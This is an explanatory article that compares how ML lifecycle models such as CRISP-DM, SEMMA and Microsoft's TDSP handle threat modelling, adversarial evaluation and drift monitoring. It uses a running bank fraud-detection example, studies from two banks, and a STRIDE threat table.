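# Safety checkpoints in machine learning development lifecycles

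## What are lifecycle models, and what counts as a safety checkpoint?

A lifecycle model, or process model, describes the phases and tasks of a machine learning project, from its first idea to its retirement. The best known is the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining (CRISP-DM), which a group of companies published in 2000 and universities still teach. It was designed for commercial analysis, such as predicting which customers will leave or how many goods a household will buy from a catalogue. Machine learning systems now also block payments, read medical scans and write software, and their mistakes can hurt people who never chose to use them. A safety checkpoint is a point in a project where someone examines a possible harm and records the result, and where a bad result can change or stop the work. The obvious candidates are threat modelling, adversarial evaluation and monitoring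 for drift after deployment.

### From training to use

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Suppose a bank wants to catch fraudulent card payments. It has records of past payments, each with details (amount, shop, country, time of day) and a label, "fraud" or "genuine". During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as well as possible. The trained model then gives each new payment a score, and the bank flags payments for checking if they score above a threshold it has chosen.

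A model can match its training examples by memorising their quirks and then do badly on new ones, so teams keep some data out of training. The guide *What is the Data Science Process?*, from the website Data Science PM, describes the usual process. The team splits its data into training, validation and test sets, trains the model on the first, and measures its performance on the held-out data. It then runs a limited live trial, often with a randomly chosen group of users whom the model does not affect, for comparison. To deploy the model, the team builds the systems that collect data, run the model and deliver its scores. Afterwards it monitors the model, retrains it when its accuracy drops, and returns to an earlier version if the new one causes problems.

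Suppose the bank's model screens 1,000,000 card payments a month, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. It flags 5,000 payments, including 1,600 of the fraudulent ones.

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 3,400 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 994,600 | 995,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of frauds that the model catches, here 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, here 1,600 out of 5,000, or 32%, so about two in three flagged payments are genuine. Plain accuracy, the share of all payments classified correctly, is 99.62%, which is lower than the 99.8% a model would score if it never flagged anything. The bank has to decide which of these measures matters before it can learn much from a test. It can also trade recall against precision, since a lower threshold will usually catch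 more fraud but bother more honest customers.

### The standard process models

The oldest model still in circulation, knowledge discovery in databases (KDD), came from academic research. Researchers coined the term at a workshop in 1989. Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996), in *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*, defined KDD as the process of identifying "valid, novel, potentially useful, and ultimately understandable patterns in data". They divided it into nine steps, in which the analyst learns about the field and the customer's goal, selects data, cleans them, reduces them to useful features, matches the goal to a type of method, chooses an algorithm, runs it, interprets the patterns, and reports the result or builds it into another system. Data mining itself is only the seventh step, but they complained that most earlier work had focused on it. They were concerned about a statistical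 danger, that an analyst who applies algorithms blindly will find meaningless patterns.

The software company SAS developed its own sequence in the 1990s for its product Enterprise Miner: sample, explore, modify, model, assess (SEMMA). *The evolution of CRISP-DM for Data Science* (Shimaoka, Ferreira and Goldman, 2024) notes that SEMMA focuses more on data management and modelling than on the business problem. SEMMA also ends with assessing the model, so it doesn't cover deployment.

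CRISP-DM was an industrial project from the start. In *CRISP-DM 1.0*, Chapman, Clinton and colleagues (2000) trace the idea to three companies in late 1996. Daimler-Benz (later DaimlerChrysler) used data mining in its own business, ISL (later SPSS) sold data mining software and services, and NCR sold data warehouses. A year later they formed a consortium with the Dutch insurer OHRA, with funding from the European Commission. The companies tested drafts on live projects at Mercedes-Benz and OHRA, took advice from a special interest group of more than 200 members, and published version 1.0 in August 2000. They acknowledged a commercial motive, since suppliers needed to show prospective customers that data mining was mature enough to rely on.

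The guide has six phases. In the bank's case they might look like this:

- **Business understanding.** The team finds out what the client wants and turns it into a technical goal. The bank wants to lose less money to fraud, so the team sets out to score every payment.
- **Data understanding.** The team collects a first batch of data, explores it and checks its quality. It may find that one group of shops never records the country.
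- **Data preparation.** The team selects, cleans and combines the data into the final dataset.
- **Modelling.** The team chooses techniques, plans how to test them, trains several models and ranks them.
- **Evaluation.** The team asks whether the best model meets the business objectives, reviews the work so far and decides whether to deploy, to go round again or to start a new project.
- **Deployment.** The team plans how to put the model into use and how to monitor and maintain it, then writes a final report.

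Chapman and colleagues expect teams to move back and forth between phases, and they draw a circle around the diagram because a finished project tends to raise new questions. Saltz, Hotz and Sutherland, in *Achieving Lean Data Science Agility Via Data Driven Scrum*, object that the model does not define how a team should know when to loop back. The guide also gives a common estimate of how effort is divided: 50–70% on data preparation, 20–30% on data understanding, 10–20% on each of business understanding, modelling and evaluation, and 5–10% on deployment. The lower ends of these ranges add up to 105%, so the figures cannot all be right, but deployment clearly gets the smallest share.

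CRISP-DM has three levels of detail below its six phases. Each phase contains generic tasks, such as "clean data", which should suit any project. Specialised tasks adapt the generic ones to particular situations, such as cleaning numbers rather than categories. The process instance records what one team actually did. Chapman and colleagues wanted the generic tasks to cover every data mining application and to remain valid for techniques not yet invented. They also told users to add whatever their own context required.

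Those two aims conflict when the subject is safety. If a critic objects that CRISP-DM has no safety task, a defender can reply that a bank or a hospital should add one at the specialised level. That reply is reasonable, but it means each team has to notice the need for itself, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the generic list is complete.

Microsoft launched its Team Data Science Process (TDSP) in 2016. It has five stages: business understanding, data acquisition and understanding, modelling, deployment, and customer acceptance. In *The business understanding stage of the Team Data Science Process lifecycle*, Microsoft tells teams to write a charter, keep it up to date, and set measurable, time-bound success criteria. One of its example prediction targets is the probability that an order is fraudulent. In *The Team Data Science Process lifecycle*, Microsoft says that teams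 may combine TDSP with CRISP-DM or KDD, and that the goal is to move a project towards "a clear engagement endpoint". That goal suits a consultancy job better than a fraud model that will run for years.

In *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019) studied Microsoft software teams building AI-based applications and used a nine-stage workflow. The online summary *Nine-Stage ML Workflow* lists the stages as model requirements, data collection, data cleaning, data labelling, feature engineering (choosing and constructing the informative variables), training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Monitoring is a separate stage here, whereas in CRISP-DM it is a planning task within deployment.

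### How many teams follow them?

*CRISP-DM Twenty Years Later*, by Martínez-Plumed, Contreras-Ochando and colleagues, calls CRISP-DM still the de facto standard "according to many surveys and user polls". The polls are small. In 2014 the data mining website KDnuggets asked its readers which methodology they mainly used. *CRISP-DM, still the top methodology for analytics, data mining, or data science* reports that CRISP-DM received 86 of 200 votes, or 43%, compared with 42% in 2007. "My own" came second with 55 votes, SEMMA had 17, the KDD process had 15, and nobody chose "none". Even a random sample of 200 people would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and these voters were self-selected. KDnuggets thought a replacement was long overdue because nobody seemed to be maintaining CRISP-DM any more.

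Data Science PM, a website about running data science projects, put a similar question to its readers in August and September 2020. *A survey study of success factors in data science projects* (Martinez, Viles and Olaizola, 2022) reports that CRISP-DM won again, with nearly half of 109 respondents. The site's readers probably care more about process than most of their colleagues do. Others have still repeated the result, despite the small sample. Course slides from Purdue University (2022) give the figure as 49% and call CRISP-DM the most used methodology, and slides from Charles University also present it as the most popular. *Implementing a Sharia Chatbot as a Consultation Medium for Questions About Islam* (2025) cites the same 49% to explain why the project followed CRISP-DM.

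A larger survey suggests otherwise. Martinez and colleagues surveyed 237 professionals in 35 countries through LinkedIn in September 2021. Only 25% of them knew of CRISP-DM, while 65% knew of the Agile Data Science Lifecycle, a rival built around short, repeated cycles of work. Just 25% usually followed any methodology, and another 29% said that it depended on the project. This sample was not random either, and Martinez and colleagues warn that the mix of respondents may have skewed the result. *Leveraging XP and CRISP-DM for Agile Data Science Projects* (2025) gives the newest figure, which is higher but hardly more informative. In a group of 13 professionals, 86% of responses put their use of CRISP-DM between "frequently" and "always". CRISP-DM may well be the most familiar named model among people who take an interest in such models, but nobody has measured well what share of all teams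 use it.

The opposite claim, that 82% of teams follow no process model at all, needs the same care. Shimaoka and colleagues make this claim, citing a 2019 publication. In *Current approaches for executing big data science projects*, a literature review, the figure refers to survey respondents from industry and non-profit organisations. It comes from *Exploring Project Management Methodologies Used Within Data Science Teams* (Saltz, Hotz and colleagues, 2018), which found that 82% of the data scientists surveyed did not follow an explicit process. The figure therefore counts people rather than teams, and a large team can supply many respondents. Teams without an explicit process may also still follow unwritten habits. The 2018 paper's abstract already generalises from people to teams, concluding from the survey that most data science teams work ad hoc.

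Later interviews suggest that there is no clear line between following a model and following none. *Evaluating Data Science Project Agility by Exploring Process Frameworks* (Lahiri and Saltz, 2023) describes organisations that borrow parts of Scrum, a method for running software projects in short fixed periods, and others that rely on ad hoc or in-house processes. A team may therefore skip a safety task that appears in CRISP-DM, or do careful safety work that no published model mentions.

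Still, following some process may go together with attention to risk. Martinez and colleagues asked respondents to rate the importance of fifteen success factors. Those who usually followed a methodology gave significantly higher ratings to a project's risks and pitfalls, version control, the route into production, and data security and privacy. But cautious people may be more drawn to methodologies, and the ratings don't show whether respondents acted on these factors.

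### Threat models, adversarial evaluation and drift

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm through a system, how, and with what consequence. In computer security, the analyst starts with something worth protecting and asks who might attack it, how, and which defences they would face. At the bank, a thief with stolen card numbers might send small payments to learn what the model lets through. A dishonest merchant might get frauds recorded as genuine, so that the next round of training trains the model to let similar frauds through.

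AI laboratories use the term more specifically, to mean a path from a model's capability to severe harm. One such path might start with a model that can correct a novice's mistakes in growing a dangerous pathogen, then run through a person who means to use that help, the materials they would still need, and a release that kills many people. The analyst asks which of these steps the model makes easier and which remain hard without it. In this sense the system is usually the tool of the attack, or in some scenarios the attacker, whereas in the security sense it is usually the target.

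Adversarial evaluation means testing a system with inputs chosen to make it fail, rather than a random sample of ordinary inputs. When people or programs play the attacker, this is called red teaming. Ordinary test sets are poor at finding rare tricks. Suppose a gang has found a way to disguise its payments and uses it ten times in the bank's million payments a month. A random test set of 10,000 payments has about a 90% chance of containing no example of the trick. Even if one did appear and the model missed it, the miss would hardly stand out, because the model already misses about four of the roughly 20 frauds in such a set. A tester who suspects the trick can make five hundred disguised payments in an afternoon and see how many get through. If the model misses 60% of them, the bank learns that the model has a weakness, but little about how often thieves will exploit it.

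Drift is a change after training in the data a model receives, or in the relation between those data and the right answer. In the bank's fraud model, *x* is the details of a payment and *y* is whether it is fraudulent. The first kind of drift, often called data drift, is a change in *P(x)*, the mix of payments that arrive. It can happen when customers travel more in summer or adopt a new way of paying by phone. Concept drift is a change in *P(y|x)*, the probability that a payment with given details is fraudulent. If thieves switch from large purchases to strings of small ones, small payments that used to be harmless become more likely to be fraudulent. In either case, the model has not changed, but its recall may no longer be the 80% that the bank measured before launch.

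### Four tests of a checkpoint

A lifecycle model can mention one of these activities without giving it any force. Four questions separate a checkpoint from a passing reference:

1. **Does the model name the activity?** The text has to mention it or describe it unmistakably in other words. General advice to think about risks is not enough.
2. **Must the activity leave a record?** A conversation with a security engineer may be useful, but six months later nobody can check what the two of them considered.
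3. **Is there a criterion?** Somebody has to say in advance what counts as a bad result. The bank might require its model to flag at least 70% of the payments that its testers disguise.
4. **Can failure stop the work?** If the model flags only 50%, someone must have the authority to delay the launch, send the model back or switch it off.

These demands already appear in the standard models, where CRISP-DM applies them to ordinary predictive performance. It requires the team to define technical success criteria near the start, write a test design, and end the evaluation phase with a decision that can send the project back. Those criteria protect the model's value to the business, and the open question is whether possible harm gets the same treatment.

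Activities often pass some of the tests and fail others. A bank may display a model's recall every week and keep the history but set no level at which anyone must act, so its monitoring has a name and a record but no criterion. Another bank may set that level but let the sales department overrule it, so the criterion cannot stop anything.

One objection is that the tests reward paperwork, since an experienced engineer who spends an hour trying to fool the model may prevent more fraud than a quarterly form. But that protection ends when the engineer leaves, and neither a manager nor a regulator can verify that it exists. A more serious limit is that the tests do not measure quality. A bank could satisfy all four by requiring the detection of only 5% of disguised payments. Showing that a criterion is strict enough requires an argument about the system and its use, which safety engineers set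 out in a safety case.

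## What do the standard models say about risk, testing and monitoring?

The CRISP-DM guide describes every task in both a short reference model and a longer user guide. The reference model lists the phases, their tasks and the documents each task should produce, and the user guide adds activities, hints and warnings. Much of the safety-related material is in the user guide, so people who know CRISP-DM only from its six-phase diagram have probably never seen it. The full text contains a list of risks, a decision that can hold a model back, and a plan for monitoring the model in use, but no threat model or adversarial evaluation.

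### Risks to the project

CRISP-DM deals with risk in task 1.2, "assess situation". Chapman and colleagues define risks as events that might affect the project's schedule, cost or result, and they name five kinds: business risks, such as a competitor getting better results first; organisational risks, such as the department that requested the project having no money for it; financial risks, such as further funding depending on early results; technical risks; and risks from the data, such as poor coverage. The team writes down the conditions under which each risk may occur and prepares a contingency plan. In task 1.4, the team works out how the risks could affect the timetable and records the results in the project plan.

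Project managers use the word "risk" in the same way. *Análise Integrativa de Metodologias de Gestão de Riscos em Projetos de Ciência* (Feitosa, 2025) compares three general approaches. PMBOK, the Project Management Institute's handbook, deals with threats to a project's time, cost and scope. The international standard ISO 31000 covers any risk that an organisation faces, and the US government's NIST Risk Management Framework concentrates on information security. CRISP-DM's list is closest to PMBOK. Under CRISP-DM's definition, a gang that learns to evade the bank's fraud model is a risk because it would spoil the result, but a customer stranded abroad after the model blocks her card is a risk only if the bank has included such customers in the result it wants.

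The list's format is still fairly close to a threat model's, since each entry has a condition, a consequence and a response, but it lacks an opponent with a motive and a method. Chapman and colleagues give no example of a technical risk. A team could enter "thieves send small payments to find out what the model lets through" under that heading, but nothing in the guide would prompt them to think of it.

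In the same task, the team should record the client's security and privacy requirements and any legal restrictions, and make sure that it is allowed to use the data. The user guide adds that the data or the solution may be subject to legal or ethical constraints. The related activities mostly concern access, such as checking who has rights to a data source and whether it needs a password. At the bank, this might lead to a rule that only fraud analysts may open the payment records. That rule would protect the data, but it would not stop a thief who never touches the database and only watches which payments go through.

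The data phases have a similar gap. In task 2.4, the team verifies data quality by checking whether the data are complete, whether they contain errors and how common the errors are. These checks suit accidental errors. If a dishonest merchant gets frauds recorded as genuine sales, the records may well pass, because no field is empty and no value is implausible.

Cleaning the data can also remove evidence of danger. *CRISP-DM 2.0 for the Semiconductor Industry and Other Complex Domains* (Gonzalez Huesca and Pechenizkiy, 2025) describes data scientists who delete outliers from sensor readings because they assume the outliers are errors. Some of the deleted readings were temperature spikes that signalled an early equipment malfunction. Under CRISP-DM, the team should decide whether a deviation is noise or an interesting phenomenon and document any noise it chooses to ignore, which offers some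 protection against this mistake.

### Testing and approval

The team's test design in task 4.2 usually relies on held-out data. For task 4.4, where the team compares its models, Chapman and colleagues also mention cross-validation and bootstrapping. Cross-validation divides the data into parts and uses each part in turn as the test set. Bootstrapping draws many random samples from the same records. All these methods estimate how well the model will do on more data like the data the team already has.

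That estimate is an average. If *P(x)* is the share of payments with details *x*, and *e(x)* is the probability that the model gets such a payment wrong, then the error rate is the sum of *P(x)e(x)* over all *x*. A rare payment has a small *P(x)* and hardly affects the sum, even if the model always gets it wrong. Missing all ten of the gang's disguised payments would lower the recall of the bank's model by only half a percentage point. An attacker looks for any *x* with a high *e(x)*, and once such a payment gets through, he can send more like it. *P(x)* then changes, and the old estimate no longer applies.

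No task in CRISP-DM has anyone try to make the model fail. Task 4.3 comes closest to adversarial evaluation. There the user guide calls for a description of the model's expected accuracy, robustness and possible shortcomings, but it gives no method for measuring robustness and no level that the model has to reach. A team that already had adversarial evaluation in mind could fit some of it into other tasks. The outline for the modelling report includes a plan for producing test data, which could cover disguised payments. Task 4.4 includes comments from experts in the field, and a fraud investigator might well spot a weakness.

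The evaluation phase contains the firmest checkpoint in CRISP-DM. In task 5.1 the team compares its results with the business success criteria set at the start of the project, and models that meet them become "approved models". The team may also try a model in the real application if time and budget permit. Task 5.2 is a quality review to find any important factor or task the team has overlooked. In task 5.3 the team lists the possible next steps with reasons for and against each, chooses one and records why.

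Whether this procedure also guards against harm depends largely on what the client wrote down as success. If the bank's criterion is to cut fraud losses by a fifth, a model that does so is approved even if it blocks thousands of travellers' cards or misses every disguised payment. The process review might catch such a problem, but only if somebody thinks of it.

The decision is also loosely defined. Chapman and colleagues do not list abandoning the idea as a possible outcome, and they include the remaining budget among the things the team should weigh. They want a named person to judge any subjective success criterion, but they leave the decision on deployment to "the project". A data scientist who thinks the model is dangerous can therefore object at a meeting, but may find that nobody there has the authority to refuse deployment.

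### Monitoring and retirement

A common criticism of CRISP-DM is that it ends at deployment and leaves out monitoring. Haakman, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised*, write that model monitoring is not explicit in it. The text of task 6.2, "plan monitoring and maintenance", shows otherwise. If a model becomes part of daily business, the reference model calls for a detailed monitoring plan, so that people do not go on using wrong results for long. The user guide then lists questions for the plan to answer:

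- What could change in the environment?
- How will the team monitor accuracy?
- When should people stop using the model? Possible grounds include an accuracy threshold, new data and a change in the application domain.
- What should happen then? The team might update the model or set up a new project.
- Will the business objectives change over time?

According to the outline for the written plan, the team should also describe what will trigger an update to each deployed result, whether a fixed schedule, a particular event or a fall in performance. For example, the bank's plan might be to return to its old rules if recall on confirmed frauds stays below 70% for a month, and to use them until it has a better model. The questions about a changing environment cover drift, although they don't use the word. CRISP-DM therefore includes monitoring and even criteria for retirement, at least on paper.

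CRISP-DM, however, has no task for carrying out the monitoring plan. After task 6.2, the team writes a final report and reviews the project, and then the project ends. Chapman and colleagues observe that the customer, rather than the analyst, often carries out the deployment steps. The team that set the accuracy threshold may have moved on by the time the model falls below it. CRISP-DM does not require the plan to name who checks the figures or who can switch the model off. *Adapting the CRISP-DM Data Mining Process*, by Plotnikova, Dumas and Milani, similarly criticizes the whole deployment phase for producing a plan but not covering the implementation.

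The plan's monitoring is also narrow. It covers the model's accuracy, and task 6.1 adds its use and benefits, but it omits complaints from people the model has harmed and signs that somebody is probing it. A fraud model could keep its recall at 80% while its false alarms shifted towards customers from one country, and a team that followed the guide might not notice.

The table applies the four tests to the three safety activities in CRISP-DM.

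| | Named? | Record? | Criterion? | Can failure stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | No, only risks to the project | List of project risks | Conditions for each project risk | Only through a contingency plan |
| Adversarial evaluation | No, only a mention of robustness | Description of the model | None | No |
| Monitoring for drift | Yes, in other words | A plan, but no log of results | Yes, in the user guide | Yes on paper, but nobody has the job |

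### SEMMA and Microsoft's two models

SEMMA offers the least guidance on risk, testing and monitoring. It has no step for discussing possible harm before the data arrive, and none for detecting harm after deployment. This is reasonable for a sequence that SAS designed around a software product, but it becomes a problem if a team treats the five steps as a description of the whole project.

The Team Data Science Process has better record-keeping and clearer duties. *Data Science Methodologies* (Martinez, Viles and Olaizola, 2021) describes a standard report for every model tested and a report on data quality. It also lists four roles with responsibilities in each phase: solution architect, project manager, data scientist and project lead. None of these roles has security or risk as a main duty. In the final stage, the customer checks whether the system meets the business need and answers the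 original questions accurately enough. This lets someone outside the team reject the model, which CRISP-DM does not guarantee. But the check happens at handover, and the customer is the bank, not the people whose payments the model blocks.

The diagram of Amershi and colleagues' nine-stage workflow, as Haakman and colleagues describe it, has arrows from evaluation and from the separate monitoring stage back to any earlier stage, so a bad result in use can send a team back to the choice of data or even the requirements. The diagram doesn't specify how bad a result must be for this to happen. CRISP-DM, by contrast, has criteria for retiring a model but no stage in which to apply them, so a team could usefully combine the two models.

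| Model | Threat modelling | Adversarial evaluation | Monitoring after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMMA | No step | No step | No step |
| Team Data Science Process | No stage | No stage, but the customer checks accuracy | No stage of its own |
| Amershi and colleagues | No stage | No stage, only ordinary evaluation | A separate stage with a route back |

### Two studies inside banks

Haakman and colleagues based their criticism on interviews at ING, an international bank with 38 million customers. They spoke to 17 people, including data scientists, engineers, managers and risk specialists, for about an hour each. Each person described a recent machine learning project stage by stage. The researchers stopped interviewing once three participants in a row had added nothing new. They sorted their notes into themes, checked them against the bank's internal documents and compared the results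 with CRISP-DM and Microsoft's two models. They concluded that lifecycle models overlooked five stages: data collection, feasibility studies, documentation, model monitoring and model risk assessment.

Nearly every task in CRISP-DM has a written output, so it is hard to fault the model for ignoring documentation. Martinez and colleagues remark that following it strictly forces a project manager to document decisions. Model risk assessment is a more convincing gap, because none of the three standard models includes it. At ING the assessment is mandatory for every kind of model, including older statistical ones. The model's owner documents it, and specialists from a separate risk department check it against regulations, ethics and the bank's own values, with closer scrutiny for more critical models. This is much closer to a safety checkpoint than anything in CRISP-DM, since it has a record,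 minimum standards and a reviewer from outside the team.

It also takes a lot of staff time. One IT manager complained that people spent 70% of their time writing documents to explain that their code was compliant. The risk department at first lacked the expertise to assess machine learning with confidence. Each new version of a model also needed at least new documents and a manual audit, which makes regular retraining difficult. If a bank retrains its fraud model every week to keep up with new tricks, a month-long review leaves the old model in place while thieves exploit it. A checkpoint can therefore cause harm by delaying updates, so its designers should consider how long it takes.

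ING's monitoring was less developed. Teams watched their models' inputs and outputs and looked for unexpected changes in the variable they were predicting. They built their own dashboards, mostly with little automation, and had no common standard. The researchers saw no stage for retiring models and suggested that machine learning was too new at the bank for one. The guide from 2000 already included criteria for retirement.

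Two of the interviewees worked on financial crime, where people have a strong reason to evade a model, but the study reports no tests with inputs designed to fool one. The closest was a live demonstration in which business staff could try different inputs and unusual cases. ING's teams tested for security, among other qualities, but the researchers saw automated tests only for correctness. The lack of reported tests with deceptive inputs is weak evidence that ING had none, because the interviews were about the stages of a project rather than its defences. The bank's communications department also approved the results before publication, and a bank may not want to describe its weak points.

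Plotnikova and colleagues studied another bank, in Northern Europe, whose data mining department recommended CRISP-DM but did not require it. They examined the documents of six projects from 2017 to 2019, interviewed data scientists and project managers, and coded 115 pages of transcripts. They found 18 gaps that staff perceived in CRISP-DM. Eight concerned requirements or the links between phases, because staff repeatedly had to return to the business problem when the data or the model surprised them. Others concerned privacy and regulation, trials in real settings, quality assurance, and support for different kinds of model.

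None of the 18 gaps concerns attackers or drift. The simpler explanation is the choice of projects, though the staff may not have considered these topics important. Two projects predicted which customers would want a product, and the others grouped customers, traced how loans were processed, sorted payments into categories and built a software library. None had an obvious opponent, so a study of six fraud models might have produced a different list.

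The bank's staff had filled some of the gaps themselves. They added peer reviews with checklists at set points in the project, covering privacy, the project's scope and goals, data quality, the modelling method and the code. They also tried out models in real business settings, because they found the guide too vague about how to do so. CRISP-DM suggests such a trial as an option in task 5.1 but does not explain how to run one. These additions show that a team can add checkpoints to CRISP-DM without replacing it.

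### What the comparative reviews found

Several researchers have compared CRISP-DM with other methods on paper. Martinez and colleagues, who later ran the survey of 237 professionals, reviewed 19 methodologies and scored each from 0 to 3 on twenty criteria. CRISP-DM did fairly well on project management, with 14 points out of 21, but got 7 out of 21 on data and information management and 0 on team management. On data security and privacy, 13 of the 19 methodologies scored 0, including CRISP-DM and the Team Data Science Process, and the other six scored 2.

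The zero for CRISP-DM is too harsh, because the guide tells teams to record security and privacy requirements. A 1 ("hardly fulfilled") would be fairer. Even so, most of the methods gave the subject little or no attention. The criterion concerns data protection, so a method could score 3 without addressing attacks that manipulate the model's inputs. None of the twenty criteria covers adversarial evaluation or monitoring for drift, so the totals don't show which methods handle them well.

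The descriptions of the individual methods are more helpful on testing and monitoring. In 2017, the company Domino Data Lab published a process that ends with a monitoring phase and suggests using control groups to track a model's performance and value. A guide from GitHub and O'Reilly Media recommends that one team build the models and a completely independent team evaluate them. Both ideas would strengthen CRISP-DM and were published before most of the criticism.

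Feitosa searched two databases for work on risk management in data science projects and selected nine of the 21 papers found. The review concludes that CRISP-DM has no explicit steps for identifying and reducing organisational or ethical risks. This is mistaken about organisational risks, which are one of the five kinds in task 1.2, but nearly right about ethics, which CRISP-DM mentions only briefly among the constraints.

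The same review also covers six published projects that used CRISP-DM, on subjects from lens coating and oil drilling to water quality and students' grades. None of the write-ups described a structured way of managing risk, and their accounts of deployment were often superficial, with little on continuous monitoring or evaluation after launch. This is the best evidence here that the monitoring plan in task 6.2 is neglected in practice. It is limited, because the sample is small and authors who want to show that a technique works may leave out the maintenance plan even if they wrote one. Feitosa prefers a newer risk framework by Lahiri and Saltz that covers ethical and social risks throughout a project, but found no case study that had applied it.

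In *From Business Problems to AI Solutions*, Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues (2026) identified 18 approaches to turning a business problem into a machine learning task, starting from 129 articles. They found that many approaches list performance measures without defining thresholds or acceptance criteria that match the business need. By the four tests, such an approach has a named evaluation but no criterion. They also list nine approaches that take constraints or rules as explicit input. CRISP-DM is not among them, although one of its required documents is titled "Requirements, assumptions and constraints".

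CRISP-DM thus says more about monitoring, security, organisational risks and constraints than researchers have credited, and different researchers underrated it on each topic. Most likely, they judged it mainly by its phases and main tasks, where these instructions are hard to see. This weakens their claims about what the guide contains, but it also suggests that the guide's design is partly at fault. A busy team will probably overlook instructions that specialists in process models missed.

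### What students learn

There is only a little indirect evidence on whether machine learning courses teach security, adversarial testing or monitoring. Haakman and colleagues interviewed people at ING, who thought courses should spend more time on the process of developing machine learning and less on techniques. They said graduates underestimated the work of collecting data and paid too much attention to a model's performance. One data scientist in the financial crime department said data scientists don't always have testing skills. The researchers concluded that courses should cover every stage of the lifecycle.

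Some interviewees also mentioned Kaggle, a website that runs data science competitions. They thought the complex models that win there are often too slow or too hard to explain for companies to use. Martinez and colleagues agree that competitions are good for education but create wrong expectations about work in industry. In a typical competition, the organisers provide the data, choose the measure and rank the entries on held-out examples. Students who learn this way practise tasks 4.2 and 4.4 of CRISP-DM a lot, but they don't need to ask who might attack the model or what will happen to it next year.

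These are opinions from one employer and one literature review, and neither study examined any syllabuses. The reported remarks on education do not mention attackers or drift. Many courses may neglect both, but showing this would require counting how many courses cover them.

### Is it enough to be generic?

Defenders of CRISP-DM usually say that users should add such matters themselves, and this need not mean starting afresh each time. Chapman and colleagues let a team adapt the generic model for a single project, or an organisation write a specialised version for all projects of one type. A bank could write its own process for fraud detection, include a list of ways thieves might evade a model, and reuse it for each project. Plotnikova (2021), in *FIN-DM*, cites adaptations for healthcare, education, logistics and online commerce, and her thesis adds one for financial services.

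Proportion is also a good argument against requiring adversarial evaluation for every project. Many data mining projects end with a report. An analysis of last year's catalogue sales, for example, has no attacker and leaves nothing in operation that could drift. If the evaluation were compulsory, most of these teams would fill in the form without thinking, and the habit might spread to projects where the evaluation mattered.

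However, CRISP-DM already includes tasks that only some projects need. Its monitoring plan matters if the model becomes part of daily business, but teams whose work ends in a report can pass over it quickly. A question about who could gain by making the model fail, and who would be hurt if it did, could work the same way. The catalogue team would answer "nobody" in a minute, while the bank would need several days of useful work to answer it.

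The instructions for adapting the model do not fill this gap either. They describe a project's context by its application domain, the type of problem, the technical difficulties, and the tools and techniques. A team could work through all four without considering how serious a mistake would be or whether anyone would try to cause one. Both questions matter in one of the guide's own examples, in which a bank uses data such as sex, age and income to classify applicants as good or bad credit risks, and accepts or rejects them accordingly. A wrong rejection can harm an applicant, and an applicant with a low income has a reason to overstate it.

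The two bank studies suggest that when a standard model leaves safety to its users, teams add the checks that outsiders demand and tend to miss the rest, though two banks are too few to settle the matter. ING's risk assessment grew out of the financial sector's long-established controls on models, and the Northern European bank tightened its privacy checks under European data protection law. Neither study reports that a team added threat modelling or adversarial evaluation.

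The defence is right that CRISP-DM could accommodate much of this with little change. Suppose the bank adds its 70% target for disguised payments to the technical success criteria in task 1.3. The team then has to include disguised payments in the test design in task 4.2 and compare its models on them in task 4.4, and a model that misses the target fails a criterion before anyone decides on deployment. Monitoring is harder to fix because it needs someone to be there after the project has ended, with time, access to the figures and the authority to switch the model off.

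## Where does threat modelling fit, and do teams do it?

A team that wants to add threat modelling to CRISP-DM can use STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat that security engineers have long used and several groups have adapted to machine learning. The team should do the analysis at the start of the project, while it can still choose different data, and repeat it when the data sources, the architecture or the use of the model changes. Surveys suggest that few teams do threat modelling, although the surveys mostly asked about defences and attitudes rather than threat modelling itself.

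### From a diagram to a list of tests

A threat modelling session brings together people who know the system and people who know how attackers work. For the bank's fraud model, they might go through these steps:

1. Draw the system. A payment travels from the shop to the bank, software turns it into the details that the model uses, the model scores it, and a rule flags it or lets it through. Later, customers' complaints, shops' replies and investigators' verdicts come back as labels for the next round of training.
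2. List the assets, meaning anything whose loss or alteration would hurt the bank or its customers. They include the payment records, the labels, the trained model, its scores and the threshold.
3. Mark the trust boundaries, where data or code arrives from somebody the bank does not control. Shops' replies cross one, and so does every software package that the team downloads.
4. Go through the diagram piece by piece and write down how somebody could abuse each part.
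5. Rank the threats by likelihood and damage.
6. Give each serious threat a defence, an owner and a test that would show whether the defence works.

Mauri and Damiani (2022) use a similar five-step procedure in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*. The analyst begins by stating which security properties the system should have and ends by checking whether known attacks would work against it. The procedure does not include choosing defences, though Mauri and Damiani admit that finding threats achieves little without guidance on how to counter them.

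Ranking the threats is the least reliable part. Suppose fraudsters who imitate small purchases cost the bank £20,000 a month, while a corrupted software package would let through £10 million of fraud but has a 1 in 200 chance of arriving in any given month. The expected loss from the package is £50,000 a month, so it ranks first. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is £10,000 and the order reverses, and the bank is unlikely to know which probability is closer.

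Scoring threats still involves guesswork. Analysts using DREAD, a companion to STRIDE, rate each threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Mauri and Damiani warn that these ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent, so they use DREAD only for a quick first look. In their example, three threats averaged 4.0, 4.4 and 5.2, and all three counted as "medium risk".

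### STRIDE and its adaptations

STRIDE helps with the fourth step, writing down the threats. *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls* traces it to Microsoft in 1999 and notes that engineers can apply it at the design stage. Each of its six threats violates a property that a secure system should have.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example in the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
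| Spoofing | Authenticity | A program poses as the model and returns low scores |
| Tampering | Integrity | Somebody changes labels from "fraud" to "genuine" before training |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee deletes the log of which model version passed a payment |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Repeated queries reveal whose payments were in the training data |
| Denial of service | Availability | Junk training records make the scores useless |
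| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A shop assistant gains access to tools meant for fraud analysts |

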